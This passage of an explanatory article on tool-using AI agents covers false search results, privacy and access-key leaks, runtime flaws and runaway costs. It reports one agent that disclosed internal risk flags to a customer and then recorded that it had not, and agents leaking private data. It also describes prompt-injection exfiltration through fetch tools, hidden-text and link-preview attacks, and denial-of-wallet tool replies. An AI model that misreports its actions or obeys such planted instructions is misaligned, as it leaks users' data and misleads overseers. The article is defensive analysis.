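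Shah and Ozgur suspect that models give too much weight to the top result, but their experiment can't confirm this because the false article was always at the top. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the position in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*. Their deep research agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the false documents were near the front of the results and in 64.5% when they were near the back, so moving false documents down the list would not have protected these agents much.

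*DRNoise* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks, offers a more convincing explanation. In each task, the agent has to work out the right answer from several records, such as delivery logs and certificates, while one false document directly states a wrong answer. Adding that document cut the accuracy of four otherwise capable models by 66 to 88 percentage points. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every run, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. When the researchers gave it all the records and the false document at once, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. This suggests that it could usually resolve the conflict but often stopped searching before it had the evidence to do so.

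This test favours the false page because no other page states an answer directly. When the researchers added a true report that also stated an answer directly, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100. A false opening time for a famous museum should therefore be less dangerous than a false claim about a small festival, because many pages give the museum's correct hours.

An agent must also find the false page before it can be misled. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested this with 641 difficult questions, each paired with a page written to support a particular wrong answer. When the researchers placed the page directly in the search results, the agent gave that answer about 80% of the time. When they mixed the pages into a collection of more than 100,000 clean documents and left the agent to search, the rate was 22.9% for the larger of two models.

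The rate of nearly one in four comes from a test in which every question had its own false page, written to match it. Less specific pages, each about one fact in a question, still gave a rate of 18.5%. The larger model answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly before the researchers added any false pages, so it often had no correct answer for a false page to change. Both models came from OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss family, and Salesforce uses the results to promote its own protective software.

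### Do warnings and filters help?

Telling a model to be careful helps a little. *SafeSearch* tested a reminder that some websites may be unreliable and found it largely ineffective. Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the share of false search answers they repeated fell from 75.4% to 70.0%. Telling the models to compare results with their own knowledge lowered the share to 67.6%, but also made them reject some correct results, and their accuracy when search results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%.

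More specific instructions can work much better. A general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score on *DRNoise* from 12 to 28 out of 100, while instructions that distinguished summaries from the underlying records raised it to 67. But whoever wrote the more specific instructions knew that the false document would be a summary, and developers seldom know in advance what form false information will take.

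*SafeSearch* had more success with a filter, a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini that removed search results it judged unreliable before the agent read them. This roughly halved the attack success rate, although the filter recognised only 44.2% of the unreliable pages. GPT-4.1-mini also had the worst result as an agent, so a model may recognise a bad source when that is its only task and still rely on one while answering a question. The researchers did not try to disguise their pages, so a filter would probably catch fewer pages from a careful attacker.

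### What can a second source catch?

For a weather forecast, the runtime can query a second service and compare the numbers with an ordinary program, so the check doesn't depend on how readily the model accepts what a tool returns. In the Philadelphia example, a second service that returned a thunderstorm would expose the false code, whatever its cause.

The check is less reliable when the two services share data sources. Open-Meteo passes on forecasts from national weather services, and another provider may use some of the same ones. If a shared source is wrong, both services will return the same error, and their agreement will make the false forecast look more reliable. The developer should find out where each service gets its data before treating the second as confirmation.

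Comparing independent services can still miss small errors. Genuine forecasts for the same hour often differ, so the program has to allow some difference, perhaps three degrees, and it will accept a false value within that margin. A larger difference shows that something is wrong but not which service is at fault. This may not matter much if the user is planning a day out, since the assistant can tell them that the forecasts disagree and suggest something indoors.

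Web pages are harder to compare, because two pages can describe the same fact in different words or copy the same mistake from a third. The agent may also find the same false page twice. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check finished reports claim by claim, but it searched the same collection, which included the false documents. Without a defence, between 60% and 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The checker reduced this to between 20% and 58%. With one model, combining the checker with a prompt to verify evidence during the research gave slightly worse results than either defence alone, possibly because the checker found the false documents again and accepted them.

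An agent that reads false search results can still recover if later results are correct. Zhang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, false results early in its search and correct pages afterwards. It scored 39.1, compared with 44.8 when every result was correct and 4.7 when the false results continued. A second source is therefore worth consulting even after the agent has read a false one.

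The agent also has to take into account what a check covers. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that an agent should decline, includes a task where a health assistant must match heart rate peaks with location and symptom records. The data were faulty, but some models ran a tool that checked only whether the times lined up, then presented the findings as certain. A second weather service could similarly mislead the travel assistant by confirming Saturday's forecast for the wrong Philadelphia.

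## How do private data and access keys leak through these calls?

Every tool call sends out data, such as a search query, a pair of coordinates or a web address. This data can contain private information, and the service that receives it may keep a record. An attacker can plant instructions on a page to make an agent leak private data, but an agent can also leak it while doing exactly what its user asked. Access keys leak in some of the same ways, and also through mistakes in the runtime's code.

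### Leaks without an attacker

Suppose the travel assistant's user is in Philadelphia for cancer treatment, as in the earlier example, and also uses a wheelchair. The search query should mention the wheelchair because it affects which events are suitable. If the model also mentions the cancer treatment, which the search doesn't need, the search provider receives a diagnosis along with the network address of the computer that sent the query. A filter that looks for passwords or card numbers would let the query through, since it consists of ordinary words.

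A weather request has to contain a location, but it seldom needs an exact one. If the agent sends the coordinates of the user's home every morning, the weather service can work out where the user lives and perhaps when they are away. Rounding the coordinates to two decimal places hides the exact address, though not the neighbourhood, and moves the point by less than a kilometre, which rarely matters for a forecast.

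When an agent opens a web page, the site's owner receives the full address, including any search terms or dates in it. An older version of *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the tool Claude uses to open pages, warns that site owners may keep this information. This applies even to customers whose agreement with Anthropic rules out storing their data, because the agreement doesn't bind the site. The runtime may also log these requests, so deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete the private details in it.

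*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) examined how agents handle private data when nobody is attacking them. The researchers, from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, wrote 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, processing a refund and booking a flight, and put sensitive information in the material the agents had to use. Each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in total. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against 5 to 15 criteria per task.

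The agents did everything correctly and safely in 15% to 58% of runs, depending on the model, the environment and the set of tasks. The figure was about 27% across all the runs the institutes scored. Most failures were partial, since the agents met at least 80% of the individual safety criteria in every group of runs.

An agent could do its job well and still leak private data. In one task, a pushy customer with a late laptop order demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's environment, two of the models met every criterion for correct work in every run but broke at least one safety rule each time. The third model met every safety criterion and did the work almost as well.

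The agents were generally careful with obvious secrets such as passwords. They did worse when a user pressed them, or when the sensitivity of a detail depended on who would read it. Their reports of what they had disclosed were also unreliable. One agent told a customer about internal risk flags on the customer's account, then recorded that it had not. Developers who want to know what an agent disclosed should therefore check the tool calls and messages it sent.

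These results are only indirect evidence about the travel assistant, because the agents in the study had email, databases, calendars and a browser, but no search or weather service. The results also depended on the environment. The best model handled Singapore's six tasks fully correctly and safely in 58% of runs in Singapore's environment, but in only 35% in Korea's. Still, one of the study's five types of failure is passing on more information than a task requires, which is also what a model does when it adds a diagnosis to a search query.

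### How reading a page can send data out

Exfiltration means sending private data to someone who should not have it. A tool that only reads web pages can do this because it has to send a request to read a page. The address it requests can contain extra text, which the server can record. If instructions injected into a page cause the model to request an address that includes private data, the runtime sends that data to whoever runs the server. The server can then return an ordinary page, so the response shows no sign of the leak.

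A pure search tool is less useful to an attacker than a fetch tool, which opens a page at a given address and can therefore contact the attacker's own server. A planted instruction might put a private detail into one of the travel assistant's queries, but those queries go only to DuckDuckGo, so the attacker would not receive it.

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make this attack possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. A single fetch tool provides the last two. The attack fails if any of the three is missing, but private data is hard to remove from a personal assistant because the conversation itself is often private. An accidental leak needs only private data and a way to send it out, so protection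 against hostile pages does not prevent it.

### Two experiments

In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models in an agent that met all three conditions. The agent had one tool for consulting a fictional company's internal documents, which contained a secret about one project, and another for opening web pages. The paper calls the second tool web search, but it worked like a fetch tool. The user asked the agent to summarize a blog post in which the researchers had hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, to look up the secret and send it to their server as part of a web address.

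Each model faced 1,068 attempts, which used 89 attack texts in their original form and in 11 altered versions. The secret reached the server in 72.4% of attempts with Grok 4, 29.1% with Mercury and 28.3% with the largest Qwen3 model. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano, never leaked it. The average rate was about 7.5%, but Grok 4 accounts for much of that, and more than half of the models had rates below 2%.

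Larger models were not consistently safer. The larger of two Hermes 4 models leaked the secret in 0.1% of attempts and the smaller in 6.0%, but the larger of two Qwen3 models leaked it far more often than the smaller. Rall and colleagues think training matters more than size. They attribute the good results of OpenAI's models to training that ranks developer and user instructions above text from tools.

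The original texts worked better on average than the altered ones, probably because the models had trouble reading some of the disguises. Many of the texts came from public collections, and some had been available since 2023, so a rate of zero shows that a model resisted old attacks. A weak model may also have scored zero because it could not complete the steps. A real attacker would have to get the agent to visit the page, whereas the researchers sent it there directly. But they tried each text only once per model, and a real attacker could keep trying.

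The agent's only protection was the model's own resistance to the attack. Help Net Security's article on the study, *AI agents can leak company data through simple web searches*, recommends checks between the agent and its external tools and control over which internal sources it can read. Restricting those sources limits what an attacker can steal if the model follows instructions on the page.

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay studied link previews. Many assistants automatically fetch the title, description and some of the text of any page linked in a conversation. An instruction in the description can then enter the model's context without the user seeing it. The researchers put a secret in the context of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and asked it to summarise pages with planted instructions.

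The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), but in none of 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the runs where it contacted the server, its answer to the user looked harmless, so someone who checked only the answers would have missed nearly every leak. A record of outgoing requests would have revealed the leaks.

In half of the runs, the planted instruction was to send the secret in four parts. This made the attack less reliable but harder to detect. The first request contained recognisable sensitive data in 26.3% of these runs, compared with 96.7% when the instruction was to send the whole secret at once. A filter that looks for a complete key in a single request could miss the fragments. The exact figures are doubtful because the paper gives a lower rate for the first three requests together (15.8%) than for the first alone, and under the paper's definition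 the rate cannot fall as more requests are counted.

The researchers also tested defences, with 30 runs for each. Without a defence, the agent leaked data every time. Telling the agent never to obey web content reduced the rate to 66.7%, while labelling the page's text as untrusted made no difference on its own. Using both reduced the rate to 56.7%. A list of permitted domains blocked every request, although *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that sent files out through a permitted domain.

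No secrets leaked with either of two filters that checked outgoing requests for them, but the reason is also unclear. A filter acts after the model has written a request, so it should not change how often the model tries to send a secret. Yet the share of runs with such an attempt fell from 100% to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious requests when the second filter was active, but they don't explain how it could have detected the filter.

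The researchers acknowledge that the setup favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the model had few other instructions, and nothing cleaned the page's text. They argue that a more capable model might be at greater risk because it follows instructions more reliably. This may be true of some models, but several of the stronger ones in Rall and colleagues' test leaked little or nothing.

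### Limiting which addresses an agent can open

Under a rule in a later version of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude cannot open an address it has composed itself, only one that has already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or in search results. This stops Claude from adding private data to an address and opening it, even when a planted instruction has fooled it.

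In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a security gap in Claude's chat service: its web fetch tool could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already identified the problem, and it closed the gap by stopping the tool from following such links.

When the tool launched in September 2025, Willison pointed out that its rule was looser than one that accepts only addresses from the user. The stricter rule would be safer, but it would stop an agent from opening pages it finds through search. According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, the tool still allows links from fetched pages by default, though developers can now turn off each source of addresses separately. Anyone who gives private data to an agent built with this tool should check that setting.

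### How access keys escape

The travel assistant has no API key to leak, but it would have one if its developer switched to a commercial search service. Such a service usually accepts any request that contains a valid key, whoever sends it.

Some services require the key in the address of each request. Anything that records the address then also records the key, including the service's and runtime's logs and any company system that monitors web traffic. An error message may also include the address of the failed request. If the runtime passes that message to the model as a tool return, the key enters the context, and an attacker could try to use a planted instruction to make the model send it out. Many services accept the key in a separate header instead, which keeps it out of the address, but a log that records whole requests will still contain it.

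Keys also leak through code. A developer may put a key in a program for testing, forget about the key and later publish the program. An agent can make a similar mistake when it moves files. One task in the Singapore and Korea study was to copy configuration files containing access tokens, keys and internal server addresses from a private code repository to a public one. Baek and colleagues report that two of the three models met every criterion for correct work, but none met all the safety criteria in more than 10% of runs.

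The simplest mistake is to put the access key in the agent's instructions so that the model can include it in tool calls. Any company that hosts the model then receives the key.

A thief with a search key can run searches at the owner's expense until the quota runs out or the owner notices. A weather key is less valuable because forecasts are often free, but a thief can still use up its allowance and leave the agent without forecasts. Neither key would normally let the thief read the user's conversations. The damage can be much greater if the key also works for other services. Some search tools, for instance, use a language model provider's key, which a thief could also use to run the model.

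The best protection is to keep an access key in the runtime, as IBM's research agent does, but this works only if no error message, log or settings file brings the key into the model's context. An agent that can read any file on the computer may find the key even if its developer never gave it to the model.

Narrow permissions reduce the value of a stolen key. If a key works only for weather forecasts and has its own spending limit, the owner's loss is small and predictable. Giving each agent a separate key makes it easier to see which agent leaked its key, and lets the owner cancel that key without stopping the other agents. Replacing keys regularly, known as rotation, limits how long a stolen key works, but it is a poor substitute for a spending limit because a thief can use up a month's allowance long before the next replacement.

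According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude's fetch tool also will not open an address that appears to contain a key or password, unless that secret appears in the developer's instructions or in the text of the user's message. This check should help if the model has found a key in a file or an error message. It does not protect keys in the developer's instructions, which is another reason not to put them there.

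### Flaws in the runtime's own code

Keeping a key in the runtime helps only if the runtime handles it safely. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. OpenClaw can run commands, read files, control a browser and use stored passwords, so an ordinary programming mistake can have serious consequences. The researchers divided the possible flaws into five categories and wrote rules for two programs that scan code for security problems.

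| Category | What can go wrong | Rules written |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt handling | Outside text enters the model's instructions or memory as if it were trusted | 7 |
| Tool and skill execution | Outside data changes a command or the choice of file | 8 |
| Permission and isolation | A tool reaches files or programs it does not need | 26 |
| Network and communication | The runtime requests an unsafe address, or puts a secret in a log or error message | 20 |
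| Authentication and authorisation | The runtime acts without properly checking who is asking | 13 |

The number of rules for a flaw reflects how many forms it can take in code, not how common it is. To measure how well the rules worked, the researchers collected the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between late January and mid-May 2026. They kept the 446 whose faulty code they could recover. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 were high in severity. The largest group, with 77 advisories, concerned ways to bypass authorisation.

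Twenty advisories concerned server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. This can happen when a runtime fetches whatever address the model supplies. The address may belong to the attacker, as in the exfiltration experiments, or to a private service inside a company's network. The agent can reach that service even though the attacker can't, and may retrieve its contents. A fetch tool therefore needs to block internal addresses as well as suspicious external ones. Anthropic's tool refuses private addresses.

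Another ten advisories concerned exposed information. In one OpenClaw advisory the researchers cite, the runtime wrote a Telegram address into an error message. Programs control bots on Telegram, a messaging service, through addresses that contain the bot's secret token, so anyone who could read the error could have taken control of the bot.

Logs can also carry an attacker's instructions to the agent. According to another advisory, OpenClaw recorded part of an incoming request in a log that the model could later read. An attacker could put an instruction in that part of the request, and the agent could read it when it consulted the log, perhaps while looking for the cause of an error. Removing secrets from the log would not prevent this, so the runtime also has to treat outside text in its logs as untrusted.

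Standard security scanners missed most of these flaws. The table shows how many each scanner found before and after the researchers added their rules.

| Type of flaw | Semgrep, standard | Semgrep, with new rules | CodeQL, standard | CodeQL, with new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request forgery (20) | 5 | 15 | 2 | 16 |
| Information exposure (10) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |

These counts are generous because a scanner got credit for flagging anything in a file that the developers had changed to fix the flaw. They also include advisories the researchers used to write the rules. However, the rules worked about as well on the 217 later advisories set aside for testing. Across all types of flaw in that group, Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8% and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%.

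Scanners have trouble finding leaks through logs because the faulty code can look normal. A line that records a web address is harmless when the address contains only a city and a date, but the same line is dangerous if the address also contains a key. To catch the leak, the scanner would have to distinguish secret values from ordinary ones. Secrets can also leak through error messages, usage reports and response headers, so no single rule covers every route.

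The new rules also raised many false alarms. On the full OpenClaw code of June 2026, the two scanners produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. One reviewer checked 25 from each and judged only three from each (12%) to be correct. The correct ones included a request to an address taken from outside data and an error response that revealed internal details. The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different, but a developer would still have to sort through many warnings to find the real problems.

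The audit covers one agent and mainly flaws that its developers had already disclosed, so the counts don't show how common such mistakes are in other agents. A developer can test for this kind of leak without a scanner by giving the runtime a fake key, sending a request that will fail, and searching the logs, the error messages and the model's context for that key.

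## How do calls use up a quota or run up a bill?

An agent can overspend with its own key while doing ordinary work, just as a thief can spend the owner's money with a stolen one. The search or weather service may charge for each request, and the company that hosts the model also charges for the text the model reads and writes. A developer comparing search services sees only the price of a request, usually about a cent or less. The charge for reading is often larger, because the model rereads the same search results at every later step.

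Some services refuse further requests once a quota runs out, so the owner loses forecasts or search results instead of money. The same fault in an agent can therefore cause a large bill with one service and an outage with another.

### What search and weather services charge

The table shows prices that two search services and two weather services published in 2026. The search prices come from Brave's *Getting started* and Tavily's *Credits & Pricing*, and the weather terms come from Open-Meteo's *Terms & Privacy* and OpenWeather's *Detailed Self-Service Pricing and Limits*.

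| Service | Free allowance | Beyond the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Brave Search | $5 of credit a month, enough for 1,000 searches | $5 per 1,000 searches |
| Tavily | 1,000 credits a month | $8 per 1,000 basic searches, $16 per 1,000 advanced ones |
| Open-Meteo | Fewer than 10,000 calls a day, non-commercial use only | A fixed subscription |
| OpenWeather, One Call 4.0 | 1,000 calls a day | £1.20 per 1,000 calls |

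Some services also limit the speed of calls. Brave accepts up to 50 searches a second. Open-Meteo allows free users 600 calls a minute and 5,000 an hour, and may block without warning any application that misuses the service. OpenWeather sets no speed limit on One Call, but its free plan for simpler forecasts allows 60 calls a minute and a million a month.

Suppose a bug makes the travel assistant request a forecast every second. With Open-Meteo's free service, the assistant would use up its daily allowance in less than three hours. With One Call, its 86,400 calls a day would cost its owner about £102 a day until somebody noticed. A paying Open-Meteo customer's bill would not change immediately. According to Open-Meteo's *Pricing*, a subscription includes millions of calls, and customers get an email when they reach 80%, 90% and 100% of their monthly volume.

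A single request can count as more than one call. Open-Meteo counts a request for 15 weather variables as 1.5 calls and a request for four weeks of data as three. The differences are much larger at Tavily, where a request to the research service runs a whole investigation and uses between 4 and 250 credits, or about 3 cents to $2 at the pay-as-you-go price. If a developer gives an agent both this service and Tavily's basic search, a model that chooses research for a question that a basic search could answer may spend 250 times as much.

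Other people's programs can also use up an agent's allowance. Open-Meteo's creator explained in a Hacker News discussion, copied by NHacker Next, that the free limits apply to each network address. On shared hosting, many customers' programs may send requests from the same address, so one of them can use up the allowance for all.

### Why an old search result keeps costing money

Model providers charge by the token, and they charge more for output than for input. The input at each step includes the whole history, so the provider charges for earlier call results again every time. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, results from the company's own search tool count as input in later steps of the same answer and in later turns of the conversation. Some providers store the history on their servers so that the runtime doesn't have to resend it, but the customer can still pay for it as input.

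Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. For N calls to the model, a starting prompt of P tokens and an average tool return of T tokens, the input adds up to:

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

The model reads the starting prompt on every call, which gives the N·P term. It reads no tool returns on the first call, one on the second, two on the third, and so on up to N − 1 on the last, which adds up to N(N − 1)/2. The real total is somewhat higher because the formula leaves out the model's own output, which also joins the history.

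An ordinary lookup task might start with a 2,000-token prompt and get back an average of 3,000 tokens per call, slightly more than the 2,500 that Anthropic estimates for an average web page. Ten calls would use 10 × 2,000 + 45 × 3,000 = 155,000 input tokens. Twenty calls would use 20 × 2,000 + 190 × 3,000 = 610,000, so doubling the number of calls almost quadruples the input. The table adds a shorter task and a very long one, with costs at $2 per million tokens, the price of both Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

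| Calls to the model | Input tokens | Input if the model read each return only once | Cost of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40,000 | 22,000 | $0.08 |
| 10 | 155,000 | 47,000 | $0.31 |
| 20 | 610,000 | 97,000 | $1.22 |
| 100 | 15,050,000 | 497,000 | $30.10 |

If all 20 tool calls in the task were Brave searches, they would cost less than 10 cents in total. The model input would cost $6.10 with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, and 6 cents with the small Claude Haiku 5.5.

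Zhang and colleagues observed this repeated charging directly in a small test with GPT-5.5. The agent had to find a fact in a three-page document, and the researchers added 400 tokens of filler to what the tool returned. When they added it only to the first page, each of the next three calls contained about 400 extra tokens, although the later pages were clean. When they added it to every page, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so its answers gave no sign of the extra cost. (The researchers left two sessions out of the token comparison because their counts had unexplained jumps.)

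Developers can avoid much of this cost with prompt caching. The provider stores the part of the prompt it has already processed and charges less to use it again. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for five minutes and 0.05 times the normal price each time it is reused. If caching worked perfectly, the input for the 20-call task would cost about 20 cents instead of $1.22, and the input for the 100-call task about $2.20 instead of $30.10. The developer has to turn caching on, and the stored text expires if the pause between calls is too long.

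Very long histories can also raise the price of each token. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, even if most of the prompt comes from the cache. The lookup task would pass that threshold on its 34th call. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model's input price doubles when the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

A single long document can have the same effect much sooner. Anthropic estimates that a research paper PDF takes up about 125,000 tokens. If the agent opened one after its first call and kept it for the rest of a 20-call task, the model would read it 19 times, for a total of almost 2.4 million tokens. Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't charge for opening the document, so a developer who watches only the tool fees would see nothing unusual. This risk is reason enough to use the tool's setting that limits how much of a page enters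 the context.

### A month's bill for a busy agent

Suppose a travel company puts a version of the assistant on its website, where it answers 1,000 questions a day. For each question, the assistant fetches one forecast, runs three searches and answers, which takes five calls to the model. With the same prompt and returns as before, it reads 40,000 tokens per question. Suppose it also writes 300 tokens per call.

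Over 30 days, the assistant runs 90,000 searches, which cost $445 at Brave after the free credit. Its 1,000 forecasts a day cost nothing because they exactly match the free allowance for OpenWeather's One Call. The assistant also reads 1.2 billion tokens and writes 45 million, at a price that depends on the model.

| Model | Charges for the model | Charges for searches | Total for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
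| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $143 | $445 | $588 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2,850 | $445 | $3,295 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $11,400 | $445 | $11,845 |

With the small model, most of the money goes to the search service, so the owner would save most by cutting searches. With Sonnet 5.5, the model costs more than six times as much as the searches. Perfect caching would bring that month's total down to about $2,020, most of it still for the model. The weather bill is negligible in every case. On a day with twice as many questions, the extra forecasts would cost £1.20.

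### Waste without an attacker

A loop is the most expensive kind of accident because it increases both the search bill and the model bill. The model may search, find nothing useful, change a word and search again, and each attempt adds more results to the history. In the 100-call example, 99 searches cost about 50 cents at Brave, while reading the results costs $30 without caching. The last ten calls cost more than $5 because the model is reading nearly 300,000 tokens each time. Since later calls cost more than earlier ones, stopping a loop halfway saves more than half the money.

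Such loops do occur. Zhang and colleagues cite a catalogue of 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. They also cite AgentDoS, a study that automatically tested 20 open-source agents and found 36 flaws that could exhaust resources, spread across 16 of the agents. Neither figure shows how often agents loop in normal use, because the catalogue lists only failures and AgentDoS was designed to find such flaws.

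Retries are a less obvious waste of money, because many runtimes automatically resend a failed request without involving the model. If the runtime tries each request three times before it reports an error, and the model then makes the same call three times, the service receives nine requests, all of which may count towards a quota. Some providers don't charge for failures. Anthropic doesn't bill for a search that ends in an error, and Tavily doesn't bill for a page it fails to extract. The model still has to process each error message, which stays in the history like any other return.

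Repeated queries are easier to prevent, particularly for weather. Open-Meteo suggests fetching a new forecast once an hour. The runtime could store each forecast for an hour and give the stored copy to anyone who asks about the same place. If all 1,000 daily questions were about Philadelphia, 24 requests would be enough. Search results are harder to reuse because two users seldom type the same query, and a page about weekend events goes out of date. Storing answers doesn't reduce the model's bill, because the model still has to process a stored forecast each time.

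### Visitors who want a free search engine

Anyone on the internet can spend a public chatbot owner's money without tricking the model or stealing a key. Someone who would otherwise pay for a search API could write a program that sends queries to the travel assistant and collects the answers. Other visitors may use the assistant as a free language model for homework or programming.

With Sonnet 5.5 and no caching, each question to the busy assistant costs about 11 cents. A program that asked one question every ten seconds would send 8,640 a day and cost the owner about $950. That rate is well below a limit meant to stop floods of traffic. There appears to be no published count of such cases, so it is unclear how much owners lose this way.

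If the owner sets only one daily budget for the whole website, a single visitor could use it up and leave everyone else without an assistant. A separate allowance for each user prevents this if visitors have to log in and cannot easily open new accounts. The owner can also make the assistant less useful as a free language model by having it decline questions unrelated to travel, though the model still has to process each question before declining it.

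### Attacks that aim at the bill

A denial-of-wallet attack aims to harm its victim by running up charges the victim must pay. The term comes from cloud computing, where customers pay each time a program runs. Unlike the visitor who wants free searches, the attacker gains nothing from the requests themselves, so they need another motive, such as harming a competitor.

*Persistent Billable State* considers an attacker who has gained control of what a service returns, where the agent's owner has already approved that service. The attacker cannot change the user's question or the agent's instructions, list of tools or budget, and has no access to the owner's account with the model provider. When the agent calls the service to answer an ordinary question, the service sends back a correctly formatted reply designed to raise the cost. The reply may be long, encourage the model to write at length,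 or give it a reason to call again. The travel assistant would face this situation if someone broke into its search provider. Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how often such break-ins happen or explain why an attacker would use one for this purpose.

The effect was measured in 243 runs, some with an attack and some without, on six families of models. The measure for each run was the total input tokens in the session divided by the tokens in its first call. The highest ratio was 14,293, with Mistral Large.

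This number sounds worse than it is because the first call is usually very short. Even without an attacker, the ordinary 20-call lookup has a factor of 305 (610,000 divided by 2,000). In the researchers' runs without an attack, the typical factor was between 24 and 55 for five of the six families, and one run reached 209. It is fairer to compare attacked and normal sessions on the same model. For Mistral Large, the median factor was 4,337 with the simplest attack and 24 without one, or about 180 times as high. This comparison is still imperfect because the normal sessions involved a different task.

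The dollar amounts are far smaller. Among the runs with a listed price, the most expensive attack cost $3.404 and the most expensive normal session cost $0.025. The median attack cost about 72 cents, and 51 of the 69 priced attacks cost more than 10 cents. These amounts are calculated with all input at full price, so caching could reduce them. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are also old, and newer ones may react differently to the same replies.

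Few owners would notice a loss of $3.40, but a compromised service could affect every user who asks a question. If the owner lost 72 cents on each of the travel assistant's 1,000 daily questions, the loss would be about $720 a day, compared with the $110 that the same questions should cost with Sonnet 5.5.

Most of the extra cost comes from making the agent work longer. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues limited every session to four calls and accounted for caching. The attacks then raised the cost by at most 31%, and one made the session slightly cheaper with one of the two providers. In the main experiment, an attack could also fail by being too blunt. All nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama 3.3 ended within two steps, while subtler attacks on the same model lasted longer and cost more.

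Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied attacks that make the model write more. Output costs about five times as much as input at current prices, so these attacks can be an efficient way to run up a bill. Their attacker controls a tool's server and can also edit the text that tells the model how to use the tool. The main scenario in *Persistent Billable State* excludes such edits. They tested six models on 464 questions from two public benchmarks.

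Mistral Large again had the largest increase, writing an average of 57,255 tokens per question instead of 87. The paper's figure of 658 times the cost per query comes from this increase. The smallest increase was about 66 times. At Sonnet 5.5's output price, 57,255 tokens would cost 57 cents, so here too the factor is large partly because a normal session costs so little.

The agents usually still gave the right answer while under attack. Llama 3.3 completed 96.2% of one benchmark's tasks, compared with 98.1% normally, so users would have had little reason to complain. The attacks also increased energy use by 100 to 560 times and filled 35% to 74% of the graphics-card memory that holds conversations in progress. IBM's travel assistant runs locally, so it has no model bill, but such an attack could still make it too slow to use.

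In the third study, *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a customer of a company that sells access to an agent for a fixed subscription and lets customers connect their own tools. The company pays for every step, so a customer can cause a loss by giving the agent work that never finishes. In the experiments, the customer added a tool that reported whether a background process was complete, and asked the agent to confirm completion before stopping. The tool's reports were accurate, but new updates kept arriving, so the process stayed unfinished and the agent kept checking.

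With one model, the number of tool calls on an office task rose from 5 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest increase, making 93.88 times as many requests as usual to a set of simulated apps. Across 20 combinations of model and business benchmark, the average increase was about 10 times. Many of these runs ended only because they reached a limit set by the researchers. The rise from 5 calls to 200, for example, stopped at a limit of 200 steps, and a different limit would have given a different factor. The researchers also chose tasks and tools that worked well together, so the average doesn't describe what a random customer could do.

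The three headline figures count different things and shouldn't be ranked against each other.

| Study | What it counts | Largest factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens in a session | 14,293 | The first call of the same session |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per question | 658 | The same model with an honest tool |
| Yu and colleagues | Tool calls or API requests | 93.88 | The same task without the attack |

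Checking tools before approving them would not have stopped the attack in *OverServe*. Five security scanners flagged none of the 22 tools that Yu and colleagues built, and the most sensitive of four research detectors flagged six. When the tool was changed to check only for updates already waiting at the first check, the agent made 22 calls and stopped normally instead of reaching the 40-call limit. A task that asks an agent to wait for something should therefore specify a stopping point that the agent can reach.

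### Shortening the history

Old returns account for most of the input in a long task, so removing them is an obvious remedy. Zhang and colleagues compared three runtime policies on two model providers: keeping every return in full, deleting all but the latest, and replacing each old return with a short summary of its facts. An ordinary program wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

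Keeping the full history cost 21% to 36% more on average than deleting or summarising old returns, after the caching discount. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded only twice with each provider when the runtime deleted old returns. With summaries, they succeeded 10 times with one provider and 11 times with the other, about as often as with the full history.

A program can easily summarise a forecast because each value is in a fixed field. If the user asks about Saturday afternoon, the runtime can reduce a week of hourly figures to one line before the model reads any of them. A web page has no fixed fields, so a program can't identify which sentence will matter later. A language model could write the summary, but that adds a charge, and the summariser may follow instructions hidden in the page. Summarising a result before the model first reads it works better with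 caching, because changing old text can force the provider to process everything after it again at full price.

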